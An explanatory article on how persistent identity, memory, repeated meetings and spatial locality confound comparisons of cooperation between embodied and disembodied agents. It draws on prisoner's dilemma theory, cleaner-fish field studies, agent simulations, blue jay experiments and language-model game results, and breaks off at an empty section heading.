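# Persistent identity, memory and repeated interaction as confounds of embodiment in agent cooperation

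## What comes with a body, and why repeated meetings matter

Embodiment, in research on artificial agents, means having a body through which to sense and act, as a robot does and a language model that only takes in and produces text does not. Researchers can test whether embodiment changes how agents cooperate by having agents with and without bodies play the same game and counting how often each kind cooperates. The standard game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Any situation with this conflict, for two or more players, is a social dilemma.

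In one such game, two robots share a workshop for a year, and each working day either of them can recharge the common batteries or leave the job to the other. In another, two language-model calls meet once. A program sends each model the rules, reads one word from each and ends the session. If the robots cooperated far more often than the models, this would not show that their bodies were the cause, because the robots also met repeatedly while the models met only once.

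But the robots differ from the model calls in more than having bodies. Each robot has a persistent identity: it is the same machine from month to month, and its partner can tell it from other machines by its shape, markings or usual bench. Each robot also keeps a record of what the other did, and the two will meet again tomorrow. The model calls have no shared past, will not meet again, and could not recognise each other if they did.

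Continuing identity, recognition, memory and future meetings are all confounds. A confound is a factor that differs between the groups an experimenter compares and could by itself produce the observed difference. If the body itself causes the factor, the factor is usually called a mediator. If memory alone could explain the robots' record of cooperation, the comparison gives no reason to think that their bodies contributed.

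Language models lack these properties by default. A model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls, so earlier text affects a new call only if someone supplies it again in the context window, the stretch of text the model can attend to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model as a function that takes a prompt x and returns a probability distribution over continuations, p(y | x). Agents, the programs that let a model use tools and carry out tasks, tend to start fresh too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, observes that developers usually build an agent to take a task, finish it and reset. *Synergy* (2026), a design for agents on open networks, describes the social consequence of lacking identity: "every interaction starts from zero, every counterpart is a stranger".

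Developers can give a software agent the continuity that a physical body would normally supply. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) specifies an agent that keeps its identity and private memory while the underlying language model and host machine change. The design also includes a "versioned executable body", but this consists of code, prompts, tools and policies.

### Physical bodies, simulated bodies and positions

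A physical body is an organism or machine that can sense the world and move or act on things in it. A simulated body senses and acts on a world inside a computer program, so what the agent perceives still depends on where the body is and what it does. Some models give their agents only a position in space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) describes a family of these models in which players occupy places on a grid, a circle or the surface of a sphere and play only against their neighbours. The players sense nothing and need not move.

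Position can still matter a good deal. When each player meets only its neighbours and copies whichever of them does best, players soon end up next to others who play as they do, and cooperators prosper when they mostly meet other cooperators. A researcher who moved a population from random pairing to a grid might see cooperation rise and attribute it to some form of embodiment, when the researcher had actually changed the partner matching, the rule that decides who meets whom. It is therefore worth asking which of the three any "embodied" agent has.

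### One round, and a known number of rounds

The payoffs below are the conventional ones. Each cell gives the row player's points, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Most authors also require that R exceed the average of T and S, here 2.5, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

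In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. A defector scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector.

Researchers studied the game in repeated form from the start. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Commenting on a draft of their report, the mathematician John Nash pointed out that a game with a set number of rounds differs from one that might always go on. With a set number, both players still have reason to defect throughout. If they know they will play exactly ten rounds, they both defect in round ten, because nothing follows it and it is an ordinary single game. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back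 to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. By the same argument, if both robots know the day on which the workshop closes, a year together gives them no more reason to cooperate than an afternoon would.

Real players rarely reason like this. In long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some language models cooperate even in the last round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 play ten-round games in all fifteen pairings, including each model against itself. When the prompt gave the exact length, four of the five cooperated in every round of every game, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. A player scores higher by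 defecting in the last round whatever it believes about its partner, so mistaken beliefs about the partner cannot explain why the other four cooperated.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may play differently. Still, the result is a reason to apply the theory carefully. The theory establishes when cooperation benefits an agent, but an agent that cooperates whether or not it is in its interest will not respond much when an experimenter changes the incentive. For that agent, the length of the game may not be much of a confound.

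### When tit-for-tat can hold

When the game has no known last round, the same two players play again after each round with probability w, called the continuation probability. Counting the first round, they can expect to play 1/(1 − w) rounds in all, which is three when w = 2/3 and ten when w = 0.9. Many papers write δ instead of w, or treat it as a discount on later payoffs, which makes little difference to the mathematics. The shadow of the future is the influence of the expected later rounds on a choice made now.

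Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, worked out how likely partners must be to meet again for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. This strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It had just won two computer tournaments that Axelrod, a political scientist, had organised.

Their proof rests on tit-for-tat's short memory. Since the strategy looks back only one move, a single act of cooperation by the partner returns the game to its starting state. Whatever was best at the start is then best again, so some best reply must follow a simple repeating pattern. If that reply opens with cooperation, it goes on cooperating for ever, and earns exactly what a second tit-for-tat player would. If it opens with defection, it either defects for ever or alternates between defection and cooperation. Those are the only two patterns that could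 do better than cooperating, which leaves three sums to compare:

- Cooperating with tit-for-tat earns R every round, or R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).
- Defecting for ever earns T once and P from then on, or T + wP/(1 − w).
- Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, or (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying through by 1 − w and collecting terms gives

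w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

It does at least as well as alternation when R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Multiplying by 1 − w² turns this into R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, and so

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat deters permanent defection when w ≥ 2/4 and alternation when w ≥ 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3 to deter both. Alternation is harder to deter because tit-for-tat forgives so fast that a player who takes the sucker's payoff in one round can get the temptation payoff in the next. At w = 0.6, for instance, a cooperator can expect 7.5 points from the whole game and a permanent defector 6.5, but an alternator gets about 7.8.

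Once w reaches the threshold, nobody can gain by defecting against a tit-for-tat partner, but this does not make tit-for-tat evolutionarily stable in the strict sense or the best strategy in general. Axelrod and Hamilton called it evolutionarily stable, and others later proved that no strategy in the repeated game is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides meant slightly different things by stability. A player who always cooperates does exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as they do, so nothing drives such a player out, which is enough to make the claim false on a strict definition. In a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty.

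Future meetings make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every value of w. Against a partner who always defects, each act of cooperation earns 0 instead of 1, no matter how many rounds follow.

Axelrod and Hamilton showed how cooperation could start. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players arrive in a population of defectors, and a fraction p of their meetings are with one another. At w = 0.9, a newcomer earns 30 points from meeting another newcomer and 9 from meeting a defector, while defectors earn 10 from each other. The newcomers do better than the defectors when 30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, which requires p to be just under 5 per cent. A little clustering is therefore enough, and position in space is one obvious way to get it.

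Not every agent responds to w, so this also needs to be checked. Pal, Mallela and colleagues told five models in the prompt how likely the game was to stop after each round (they call this stopping probability w, the reverse of its meaning here). The corresponding continuation probabilities were 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude and Llama gave the same answers throughout, even at 0.5, which is below the tit-for-tat threshold. As the expected game got shorter, GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after a round of mutual defection, and Gemini cooperated less in the opening round.

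### When a defector is hard to trace

The derivation so far assumes that a player knows who defected and remembers it at the next meeting. This probably holds for robots in a shared workshop, but it may fail for agents whose names change between meetings or that keep no records. The calculation below extends the standard argument to such cases, using illustrative rather than experimental numbers.

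Let players punish by permanent retaliation: whoever catches a partner defecting never cooperates with that partner again. Let q be the probability that the victim traces a defection to its author. Someone who defects once against a cooperating partner gains T − R on the spot. With probability 1 − q nothing else happens. With probability q the defector earns P instead of R in every later round, a loss that adds up to w(R − P)/(1 − w). Cooperation is therefore worth keeping up when

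T − R ≤ q · w(R − P)/(1 − w).

With the payoffs above, T − R and R − P are both 2, and the condition shrinks to w ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Chance of tracing a defection (q) | Lowest w that supports cooperation | Expected rounds at that w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 |

The threshold at q = 1 is lower than the 2/3 required for tit-for-tat because, under permanent retaliation, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating cannot regain cooperation. Milder punishment would raise the thresholds, and false accusations, which the sketch leaves out, might raise them too.

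Recognition and memory both affect q. Suppose a victim recognises the culprit half the time and, independently, still has the record of the offence one time in five. Then q = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the players need to expect at least eleven rounds. If either probability is zero, q is zero, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes zero, and no game is long enough. An agent that remembers every event but cannot tell its partners apart can therefore deter a defector no better than an agent that forgets everything. An organism that stays with one partner for life does not need to tell partners apart, because nobody else could be the culprit. Modellers can set these factors separately. *Evolving cooperation*, a simulation of the repeated game built to study individual recognition, varied both how many past interactions a player could remember, from one to five, and how long a pair stayed together.

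The two robots in the workshop can expect 250 rounds, so w = 0.996. With that many rounds, cooperation is worthwhile even if only one defection in 200 is discovered. For the two model calls, w and q are both zero. The two pairs are therefore at opposite ends of the range on both quantities that determine whether cooperation is worthwhile, and the formula has no term for having a body.

### Reputation as a substitute for meeting again

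Everything above concerns direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated it. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated others, which it knows through observation or reputation. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that direct reciprocity requires a lot of memory in a large population, because each agent has to recall its last dealings with everyone it might meet. Reputation reduces the memory needed. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* notes, in discussing large-scale cooperation, that reputation can also give people a reason to cooperate with someone they will probably never see again.

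The size of the effect can be striking. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, study a population of n players who meet in random pairs. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Everyone else watches, and each observer misreads a move with probability ε. For direct reciprocity they find that cooperation can be an equilibrium only if w > c/b, which is also where both tit-for-tat conditions end up in a game with these payoffs. For indirect reciprocity the requirement is

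w > c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

With 50 players, a benefit one and a half times the cost, and observers who err once in a hundred times, direct reciprocity needs w above 0.67, while indirect reciprocity needs it above roughly 0.04. This advantage depends on the observers' reliability, which plays roughly the same role for reputation as q does for a single pair. As observers become less reliable, the term in brackets shrinks and then turns negative, and reputation stops helping.

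Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi also examine generalized reciprocity, in which an agent passes on to its next partner whatever treatment it last received from anyone. This requires memory but not recognition, so it comes close to removing recognition while keeping memory. In theory, it can support cooperation under the same condition, w > c/b. But in their evolutionary simulations, where players imitate successful strategies and new ones occasionally appear, the population drifted to defection both when w was 0.5 and when it was 0.99. Only indirect reciprocity produced cooperation at 0.5, while direct reciprocity did best at 0.99. This is decent evidence, at least for simulated players, that memory does little for cooperation unless it is memory about a particular individual.

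### Feuds

Identity, memory and repetition can lower cooperation as well as raise it, so a comparison that ignores them can understate the effect of a body as well as overstate it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner copies the defection, the first player copies that, and the two keep punishing each other in turn until another accident breaks the pattern. Over a long game with any such error rate below one half, however small, their average falls from 3 points a round to (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins. A pair that always cooperated and remembered nothing would lose only one point between them from the same accident and then go back to cooperating.

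A record of past rounds might well lower cooperation in some language models if it includes a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues asked each of five models fifty times how it would open the game. Four cooperated every time, and Gemini cooperated 41 times. When the prompt reported that the partner had exploited the model in the previous round, only Llama ever cooperated, in 13 of its 50 trials.

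The Max Planck Society's *An eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth*, a summary of experiments on vendettas, suggests that regularly changing partners may prevent them, since a person with a grievance can leave instead of retaliating. The experiments only partly support the idea that lasting pairs lead to feuds. Participants seldom punished each other in a two-person prisoner's dilemma. In a group game they retaliated often, sometimes at a heavy loss to themselves, and most of all when the first punishment had seemed unjustified or ambiguous. Two robots that share a workshop for a year could develop a working partnership or a feud, and the length of their acquaintance does not determine which.

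## Staying in one place as a substitute for recognition and memory

Bacteria cannot tell one neighbour from another, yet many live in lasting partnerships with larger organisms. After working out when tit-for-tat can hold, Axelrod and Hamilton used the last part of their 1981 paper to discuss how such partnerships could survive. They argued that a defector must not be able to escape retaliation. The victim must therefore be able to single out the defector among many anonymous others (a high q, in the notation used above), and the two must be likely enough to meet again (a high w).

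Animals that recognise individuals can pick out from a crowd the one that defected. People recognise each other mainly by face, and Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that damage to one part of the brain can destroy this ability and leave most others intact. Organisms that can't recognise individuals can get much the same result by interacting with very few partners.

### Constant contact and fixed meeting places

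Partners that never separate can do without recognition, and they are bound to interact again. Examples are a hermit crab and its sea anemone, a cicada and the microbes inside its body, and a tree and the fungi on its roots. Axelrod and Hamilton admitted that nobody knew whether these partners respond to defection.

The other way is to meet at a fixed place. On reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish that could eat the cleaners. Axelrod and Hamilton noted that this cleaning happens where fish keep to home ranges, and seemed to be unknown in the open sea, where fish mix freely.

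They offered three contrasts in support:

- Ant colonies take part in many partnerships with other species. Honeybee colonies, which change their home more readily, have many parasites and no known partners of this kind.
- The small freshwater animal *Chlorohydra viridissima* passes its green algae on through its eggs, and the association is stable. Two other hydras do not pass algae on, and in them the algae reportedly behave like an infection.
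- Male territorial birds react much more aggressively to a recording of an unfamiliar male than to one of a neighbour, whom they will meet again.

The hydras are the best comparison, because they are closely related and differ mainly in whether the partnership outlasts the host. Ants and honeybees differ in too many other ways. The birds recognise each other by song, so their territories only reduce the number of individuals they have to learn. A stranger may also be a greater threat than a neighbour if it is looking for a territory.

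Axelrod and Hamilton also expected cooperation to fail when a lasting partnership nears its end. Normally harmless gut bacteria can contribute to a dangerous infection when the gut is perforated, and Axelrod and Hamilton speculated that the bacteria are responding to a host that may soon die. Fig trees and wasps cooperate without a lasting partnership. If a wasp lays eggs in nearly all of a young fig's flowers and pollinates too few, many fig trees drop the fig and the wasp's offspring die. The tree doesn't need to remember the wasp, because the evidence of poor pollination and the wasp's offspring are both in the fig.

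### What later work on cleaner fish found

Cleaner fish have become a standard test of these ideas, partly because biologists can count how often they cheat. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, keeps a small territory called a cleaning station, where other fish come as clients. It prefers a client's protective skin mucus to its parasites, and the client usually jolts when the wrasse cheats by biting off mucus. According to *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish*, a wrasse inspects about 2,300 clients a day, and some individual clients receive up to 144 cleanings a day.

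A client can respond to a bite without recognizing the cleaner by sight. Bshary and Noë explain in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* that resident clients can reach only one station, and they chase a cleaner that bites them. Visiting clients can reach several stations and tend to go elsewhere after poor service. In both cases, the cleaner's fixed location substitutes for recognition. Visiting clients punish the cleaner by changing partners, a response that the 1981 argument left out.

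A closely related species, *Labroides bicolor*, roves over a large area and cheats more often than the station-keeping species, according to earlier fieldwork cited in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026). The two species may differ in other ways, but the same pattern appears within individual fish. *The shadow of the future* (Oates, Manica and Bshary, 2010) reports on ten roving cleaners in French Polynesia. On average, half of each fish's cleaning took place in about 11 per cent of its range. Clients jolted less in the heavily used areas, where they were likely to meet the same cleaner again sooner, and differences in the clients' species or size did not explain this. The body stays the same in this comparison while the chance of an early second meeting changes, although the fish chose where to go.

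Other findings suggest that location may not simply replace recognition. Cleaner wrasse can tell individual clients apart, according to *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*. In *To clean or not to clean*, Dunkley, Ward and colleagues (2020) also found two adults on five of the six adult stations they watched in a tidal lagoon on the Great Barrier Reef. A client that avoids such a station after a bite punishes both cleaners. Adults in this lagoon also left their stations to look for clients, yet they bit clients less often than juveniles did, so staying in one place is not all that matters.

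Reputation may explain some of the good behaviour at stations. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) report in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that cleaners from reefs crowded with cleaners and clients generally cooperate more when other clients are watching. A fixed place can therefore support indirect as well as direct reciprocity.

The most important correction to Axelrod and Hamilton's model, in which each side makes one move per meeting, is that a cleaner takes many bites in a visit and the client can leave after any of them. Pessina and colleagues cite earlier models in which this is enough for both fish to benefit even if they never meet again. That would explain why cleaning also occurs with clients from the open sea, contrary to the 1981 account, and with roving cleaners.

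Their own model also leaves out future meetings. A client with few parasites left has little reason to stay, so the cleaner does best by cheating less as the visit goes on. To test this, they offered twelve fish of each species a plate of fish flakes and prawn. The fish preferred prawn, but each time one ate a piece, the experimenters took the plate away with a probability of one half. Both species ate more flakes before the second piece of prawn than before the first. Repeated meetings may well raise the general level of cooperation, as the comparison between stations and roving suggests, but cleaning does not depend entirely on them.

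### Epstein's agents without memory or marks

Cleaner fish still react to what a partner does. In the late 1990s, Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* simulated agents that cannot react at all. Each is born a cooperator or a defector and never changes. The agents have no memory and no marks by which others could tell them apart.

1. The world is a grid of 30 by 30 sites, with opposite edges joined. One hundred agents start at random sites with random strategies.
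2. In each time step every agent takes a turn, in random order. It moves to a random site within its range of vision, which is one step north, south, east or west, and plays one round with a random neighbour.
3. Both players add the result to their wealth. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = −5 and S = −6.
4. An agent dies if its wealth falls below zero.
5. An agent with more than 10 units has a child if there is an empty site next to it. The child inherits its strategy and takes 6 units of its wealth.

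Suppose a fraction c of the agents that a player meets are cooperators. A cooperator's expected payoff per round is 5c − 6(1 − c) = 11c − 6, and a defector's is 6c − 5(1 − c) = 11c − 5. If players meet at random, c is the same for everyone, so defectors expect one point more per round than cooperators.

On a grid, c can differ between cooperators and defectors. If c₁ is the share of cooperators among the agents that cooperators meet, and c₂ is the share among those that defectors meet, then cooperators do better when 11c₁ − 6 > 11c₂ − 5, or c₁ − c₂ > 1/11. This is a difference of only about nine percentage points.

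Births next to the parent can produce this difference. A newborn cooperator that plays one round with its parent goes from 6 units to 11, which is enough to have a child. A newborn defector that plays one round with its parent drops to 1 unit, and another such round kills it. Defectors gain from living beside cooperators, but as defectors multiply, more of their neighbours are also defectors.

Epstein ran the model thirty times and counted the agents after 500 steps. The runs averaged 779 cooperators and 121 defectors, and none had fewer than 752 cooperators. Limiting lives to 100 steps made little difference to the averages. When he also cut the reward for mutual cooperation from 5 to 1, the population went through cycles. Defectors invaded the cooperative areas, ran out of cooperators to exploit and killed each other off, and then the surviving cooperators spread again. Some of these runs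 ended with only cooperators and others with no agents at all.

Cooperators also survived for 10,000 steps when half of all children had the opposite strategy to their parent's, but this is weak evidence about clustering. At that rate, a child is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever its parent does, so families no longer form clusters and even defectors keep producing cooperators.

Two other changes led to universal defection. One was to pair agents at random from the whole population. The other was to keep the grid but add 6 to every payoff, making them 12, 11, 1 and 0. This doesn't change the differences between payoffs, and the tit-for-tat conditions depend only on those differences. In Epstein's model, however, two defectors who meet now gain one point each instead of losing five. They no longer starve, so areas full of defectors can last.

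Cooperators can take over without negative payoffs, as Epstein found in one setting where agents also had very short lives. Still, local interaction alone was not enough. Epstein's payoffs also make the dilemma unusually mild. Tit-for-tat would need a w of only 1/11 with them, compared with 2/3 with the conventional payoffs.

### Meeting the same partner and meeting the same kind

At a cleaning station, location brings the same two fish together again, and the cleaner has a reason to hold back because the client can respond. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) note in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* that cleaners scrape indiscriminately at clients under anaesthetic. Epstein's cooperators never respond to anything, so although they may well play the same neighbour many times, they keep cooperating with a defector until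 one of the two moves away or dies. Location helps them only by changing who their neighbours are.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by erasing the agents' memories between rounds. This should reduce cooperation that depends on reciprocity but not cooperation that depends on clustering.

Biologists call the second effect population viscosity, the tendency of offspring to stay near their parents, which Hamilton proposed in 1964 as a way for altruism to evolve. In *Location, Location, Location*, Grim, Wardach and Beltrani (2006) showed that it can determine whether cooperation spreads even when agents can reciprocate. They filled a grid with eight simple strategies, including tit-for-tat, and had every cell play 200 rounds with each of its eight neighbours. Permanent defection took over when the highest-scoring cell on the whole grid placed copies of itself at random sites, but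 tit-for-tat took over when each cell instead copied its best neighbour if that neighbour had scored higher.

Neighbours played equally long games in both versions, so repetition alone did not protect tit-for-tat. The global rule may be unusually harsh, though, because a defector surrounded by unconditional cooperators scores 8,000 points, while no tit-for-tat player can score more than 4,800. Early on, the rule therefore favours whichever defector has the most unconditional cooperators as neighbours.

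### Whether software can copy locality

A grid keeps each agent with the same partners and also makes those partners neighbours of one another or of the same third parties. *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes* (Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, 2001) separates these two effects in simulations of 256 agents playing four-move games with the conventional payoffs. Each strategy consisted of three probabilities of cooperating: on the first move, after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. After every period, each agent copied, with some errors, the strategy of the best-scoring agent it had met if that agent had scored higher than itself. The table gives the average payoff per move late in the runs, where 3 means full cooperation and 1 means full defection.

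| Who plays whom | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 1.091 |
| Fixed neighbours on a grid | 2.557 |
| Random partners, kept for the whole run | 2.575 |
| Random partners, kept, but the choice need not be mutual | 2.480 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a stand-in each period | 2.385 |
| The same, with a 30% chance | 2.100 |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 1.257 |

Random partners supported cooperation as well as neighbours on a grid did, provided each agent kept the same partners. *Beyond Geography*, a 2002 account of the same comparison by Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen, also reports that the two arrangements reached a high level of cooperation about equally fast, after 26 and 24 periods on average.

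The agents keep no record of earlier periods, so fear of later retaliation cannot explain their cooperation. Cohen and colleagues attribute the result to copying. When a cooperative agent does well, its partners adopt its strategy, and in the next period it plays against its own imitators. A successful defector is also copied, and then has to play against other defectors. This works only if agents learn from their partners or leave offspring beside them. Two robots with fixed programs that shared a workshop would meet repeatedly, but neither would adopt the other's strategy.

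Locality is arguably part of embodiment, because a physical body is always in one place and takes time and energy to move, which limits whom an agent can meet. In a study of the overall effect of giving agents bodies, locality is a mediator. If the study asks whether bodies have any effect beyond this limit, locality belongs with partner matching, because a program can reproduce it with a fixed list of partners. A body also doesn't guarantee locality, as the roving wrasse shows. An experimenter should therefore give embodied and disembodied agents the same matching rule, and the same caution applies to language-model agents that move about in a plane.

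Giving software agents a list of partners does not reproduce everything about physical encounters. A fish has to swim to another station, whereas a software agent may be able to drop a partner without effort unless someone prevents it. Bodies also affect how easily an animal can end an encounter. Bshary and Noë describe a pufferfish that swims too poorly to get away from a cleaner quickly and that jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner. This disadvantage comes from the fish's body, not from where it lives, although a programmer could create a similar one by preventing one agent from ending a session.

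## Blue jays and people: changing the future while the body stays the same

Biologists watching a reef cannot control which fish meet, and they rarely know whether the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs, the partner and the chance of another round, then change one of these while the players' bodies stay the same. Researchers have done this with captive birds and with students at computer terminals.

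### Jays and a partner with no choice

Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put sixteen blue jays into eight fixed pairs. Each pair lived in neighbouring V-shaped compartments, each with one perch at the back and two at the front. When the front lights came on, a bird hopped to one of its front perches. Choosing the perch nearer its partner counted as cooperating, and choosing the other counted as defecting. Opaque walls kept each bird from seeing its partner until it had hopped forward.

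One bird in each pair, the subject, chose freely. The other, which the experimenters called the stooge, saw only one lit perch and had learned to hop to it, so a computer could make it play either tit-for-tat or permanent defection. The subject earned four food pellets when both birds cooperated, six when it alone defected, two when both defected and none when it alone cooperated.

Against tit-for-tat, a bird that defects once gains two pellets immediately but loses four on the next play if it then goes back to cooperating. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the bird values food on the next play at least half as much as food now. Many animals value later food much less than that, a tendency called temporal discounting. *Why be nice?* (Stevens and Hauser, 2004) gives a formula and discount rate for pigeons that make food five seconds away worth only about 23 per cent as much as immediate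 food. The jays played in groups of four, with five seconds between plays and almost six minutes between groups.

To reduce discounting, Stephens and colleagues had the pellets drop into a transparent box with a flap at the bottom. In the "accumulated" treatment, the flap opened only after the fourth play, so the bird could see the pellets pile up but could not eat them until then. In the other treatment, the flap opened after every play. When food accumulates, the bird receives the gain from defecting on one of the first three plays at the same time as the loss on the following play.

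The experiment combined two partner strategies with two ways of delivering food, and each subject went through all four treatments in random order. Before each treatment, the subject played an easier game, in which cooperating always gave the higher payoff, until it cooperated at least 80 per cent of the time for two days in a row. The payoffs then changed to those of the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 free choices, which took five to seven days. The experiment therefore tested whether subjects that were already cooperating would continue.

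When the partner always defected, cooperation fell towards zero, whether or not food accumulated. When the partner played tit-for-tat and food accumulated, cooperation stayed high and was still raised in all eight subjects at the end. When food came immediately under tit-for-tat, three subjects kept cooperating and the other five drifted towards defection.

Stephens and colleagues show the cooperation rates only in a graph, but they give numbers for how likely a subject was to cooperate after each outcome against a tit-for-tat partner.

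| What happened on the previous play | Food accumulated | Food at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.755 | 0.686 |
| Subject defected, partner cooperated | 0.644 | 0.381 |
| Subject cooperated, partner defected | 0.587 | 0.496 |
| Both defected | 0.394 | 0.225 |

Because the partner played tit-for-tat, these four probabilities determine an overall rate of cooperation. If they had held throughout, the subjects would have cooperated on about 64 per cent of plays when food accumulated and 41 per cent when it did not. The two conditions differed mainly in how readily a bird resumed cooperating after defecting.

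The bird, its partner and the number of plays were the same in all four treatments, yet cooperation ranged from almost nothing to roughly two plays in three. Having a body and meeting the same partner a thousand times was not enough to make the birds cooperate. With only eight subjects, some of the evidence is thin. The evidence that the partner's strategy affected cooperation is very strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence that lasting cooperation needed both a reciprocating partner and accumulated food is much weaker (p = 0.034).

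### Impatience that the schedule created

A follow-up by the same team, *Effects of temporal clumping and payoff accumulation on impulsiveness and cooperation* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2006), makes the role of discounting less clear. Six jays chose between one pellet soon and three pellets later. Accumulating the food made the birds more patient, but only when trials came in groups of four. Grouping alone had made them less patient, so accumulation only returned their patience to about its level with evenly spaced trials.

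Spacing out the plays wasn't enough to sustain cooperation without accumulation in *The economic basis of cooperation* (Stevens and Stephens, 2004). Four pairs of jays chose freely for 1,700 trials, with 45 seconds between plays. Each bird kept the same partner throughout and received food immediately. By the last third of the trials, both birds in a pair cooperated only 5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen perches at random. Neither bird had a partner that reliably reciprocated, so this doesn't settle whether patience or reciprocity was missing. In another treatment, where a bird could feed only its partner and gained nothing by defecting, the rate was 54 per cent.

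The 2006 article also reanalyses the original prisoner's dilemma data by each play's position in its group of four. Subjects cooperated about equally often on the first play whether or not food accumulated. They cooperated less on the next three plays, and the drop was larger when food came immediately.

Stephens and colleagues offer two explanations but find neither convincing. The birds may have treated each group as a game of exactly four rounds and defected as the end approached. But against tit-for-tat, a bird that cared only about the current group would gain by defecting only on the fourth play, and cooperation dropped right after the first. Alternatively, the birds may have forgotten how the game was going during the six-minute wait and returned to the cooperative habit they had learned in the easier game. If so, forgetting increased cooperation, even though memory is expected to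 support it in a repeated game.

### Whether the jays reciprocated

Stevens and Hauser concluded that the jays showed "no evidence of TFT-like strategies" (TFT is tit-for-tat). They argued that reciprocity is rare in animals because it requires patience, a sense of quantity and a good memory. The probabilities in the table support their conclusion about tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player never cooperates just after its partner has defected, but these subjects did so about half the time. In the freely choosing pairs of 2004, the birds mostly repeated their own last choice. A jay cooperated 67 per cent of the time after it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and 23 per cent of the time after it had defected and its partner had cooperated.

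Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, replies that tit-for-tat is too narrow a test. He defines reciprocity as any help that an animal adjusts to the help it gets back, and he objects that the jays had to learn an artificial task without natural or social cues. On this broader definition, the 2004 birds arguably count as reciprocators, since they cooperated more often after their partner had cooperated. *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, a study of rats, lists blue jays among the reported cases of reciprocity.

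The 2002 experiment can't really support either side, because the stooge received two pellets on every play whether the subject cooperated or defected. A jay could have treated the game as a foraging problem in which one perch gives more food now and the other gives more later. Stephens and colleagues did not run a version with an empty second compartment, which would have shown whether another bird's presence made any difference.

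The evidence for reciprocity is better in rats. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), rats met four partners on four consecutive days, some helpful and some not. On the fifth day, each rat could give food to one of the four, and it closely matched the help that partner had given. To do this, a rat has to tell its partners apart and remember what each one did.

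Impatience seems to matter in other birds too. Chia and Dubois (2017), in *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, paired zebra finches by self-control. Self-controlled pairs reached high levels of cooperation with a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and impulsive pairs cooperated less. So the shadow of the future depends on how much an agent values another round as well as on w, the chance of having one. An experimenter who compares robots with language models would have to check for differences in both.

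### The same expected length, with and without a known end

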